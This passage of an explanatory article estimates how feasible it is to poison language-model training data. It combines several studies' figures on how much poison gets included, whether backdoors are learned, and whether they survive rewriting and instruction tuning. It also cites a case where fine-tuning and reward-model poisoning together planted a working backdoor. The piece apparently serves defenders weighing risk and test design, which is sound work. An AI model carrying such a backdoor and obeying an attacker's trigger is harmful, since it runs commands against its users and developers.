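The second attack therefore needs 240 times as many attempts as the first. Nobody has carried out an attack that combines 250,000 attempts with an agent that obeys the attacker on 92.7% of prompts, and one attack probably couldn't achieve both figures. Even with 2,500 documents, Hu's rare string produced the command at least once on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in a run with the full dose.

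Even the figure of 60 million combines two studies, because it is based on the assumption that Hu's poison is as long as Souly's documents. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time and the inclusion probability stays at 0.1%.

| Poison | Tokens in each | Number needed in the training set | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly's gibberish documents | 1,680 | 250 | 250,000 |
| The same amount of text as short comments | 50 | 8,400 | 8.4 million |
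| Souly's documents, if the developer rewrites web pages | 1,680 | 250 | 21 million |
| Hu's dose in documents of Souly's length | 1,680 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Hu's dose in documents of Hu's length | 200 | 500,000 | 500 million |
| Hu's dose as short comments | 50 | 2 million | 2 billion |

The third row uses Graf's finding that gibberish survived in only 1.2% of pages that a language model had rewritten. The estimates differ by a factor of 8,000, and no row takes all its numbers from tests on the same poison. Graf's inclusion probability applies to short comments, but neither Souly nor Hu trained a model on short comments. Documents of 1,680 tokens would rarely fit in a comment box, and if they were posted as separate pages, they would have to pass the filters without a genuine article around them.

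Inclusion and effect can be combined more safely using Graf's own study, because it measured both for similar comments. At the measured inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would need about eight million attempts on random pages to reach the study's lowest dose. After instruction tuning, that dose changed the largest model's preference by 2.3 percentage points. This result is much less alarming than the headline figures, but it applies to one kind of poison in models far smaller than commercial ones.

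### A full test or a chain of stages

Measuring stages separately is not wrong in itself. The probability that an attack does harm is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(I)\; P(B \mid I)\; P(S \mid I, B)\; P(A \mid I, B, S)$$

*I* means that enough poison enters the training set, *B* that the model learns the backdoor, *S* that the backdoor survives later training, and *A* that the trigger appears and works. The formula is exact if researchers measure each factor on the output of the previous stage, but it can be badly wrong if they measure the factors on different poison or assume that the other stages are clean.

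Rewriting can alter the poison before it reaches the next stage. In Graf's test, planted claims survived rewriting in 65.3% of pages but kept their question-and-answer form in only 34.3%. That form may affect whether the poison survives instruction tuning. At the highest dose, unlabelled questions and answers shifted the largest model's preference by 18.2 points after pretraining but had no measurable effect after instruction tuning, while those marked "Q" and "A" still had an effect of 2.2 points. That difference is small enough to be chance. Still, multiplying the 65.3% by a success rate for labelled text would count pages that no longer contained such text.

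Testing each training stage separately is more misleading when an attacker can poison two of them. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the data for a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning poison had almost no effect after clean reinforcement learning, and poisoning 5% of the reward model's data did little by itself, but the two together produced a working backdoor. A developer who tested each stage alone would have concluded that both attacks had failed.

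Testing each stage of an attack separately is enough to show that a route is closed. Graf's team could rule out advertisements as a route without training a model, because the crawler's text never contained the advertiser's words. Separate tests also help a developer decide which stage to strengthen, and they give a rough range for the attack's overall success rate if the estimate for each stage includes its uncertainty. An end-to-end test is needed to claim that a particular attacker can succeed against a particular system, or that a system is safe when the attacker may reach several stages.

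Hu and colleagues describe their experiment as end to end. It follows the poison from pretraining to the finished agent, but it starts with the documents already in the dataset and ends before anyone runs the command. Only a developer could test the whole path on a leading model. The developer could put harmless, distinctive text on websites whose owners agree, run its usual crawler and filters, and check the finished model for the planted behaviour. Other companies' crawlers would probably collect the text too, so it would have to be harmless in any model.

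If the behaviour did not appear, the developer would need records from each stage to find out where the attack failed. The developer could get many results from a single training run by planting dozens of different markers at different doses beforehand, although the results would not be fully independent.
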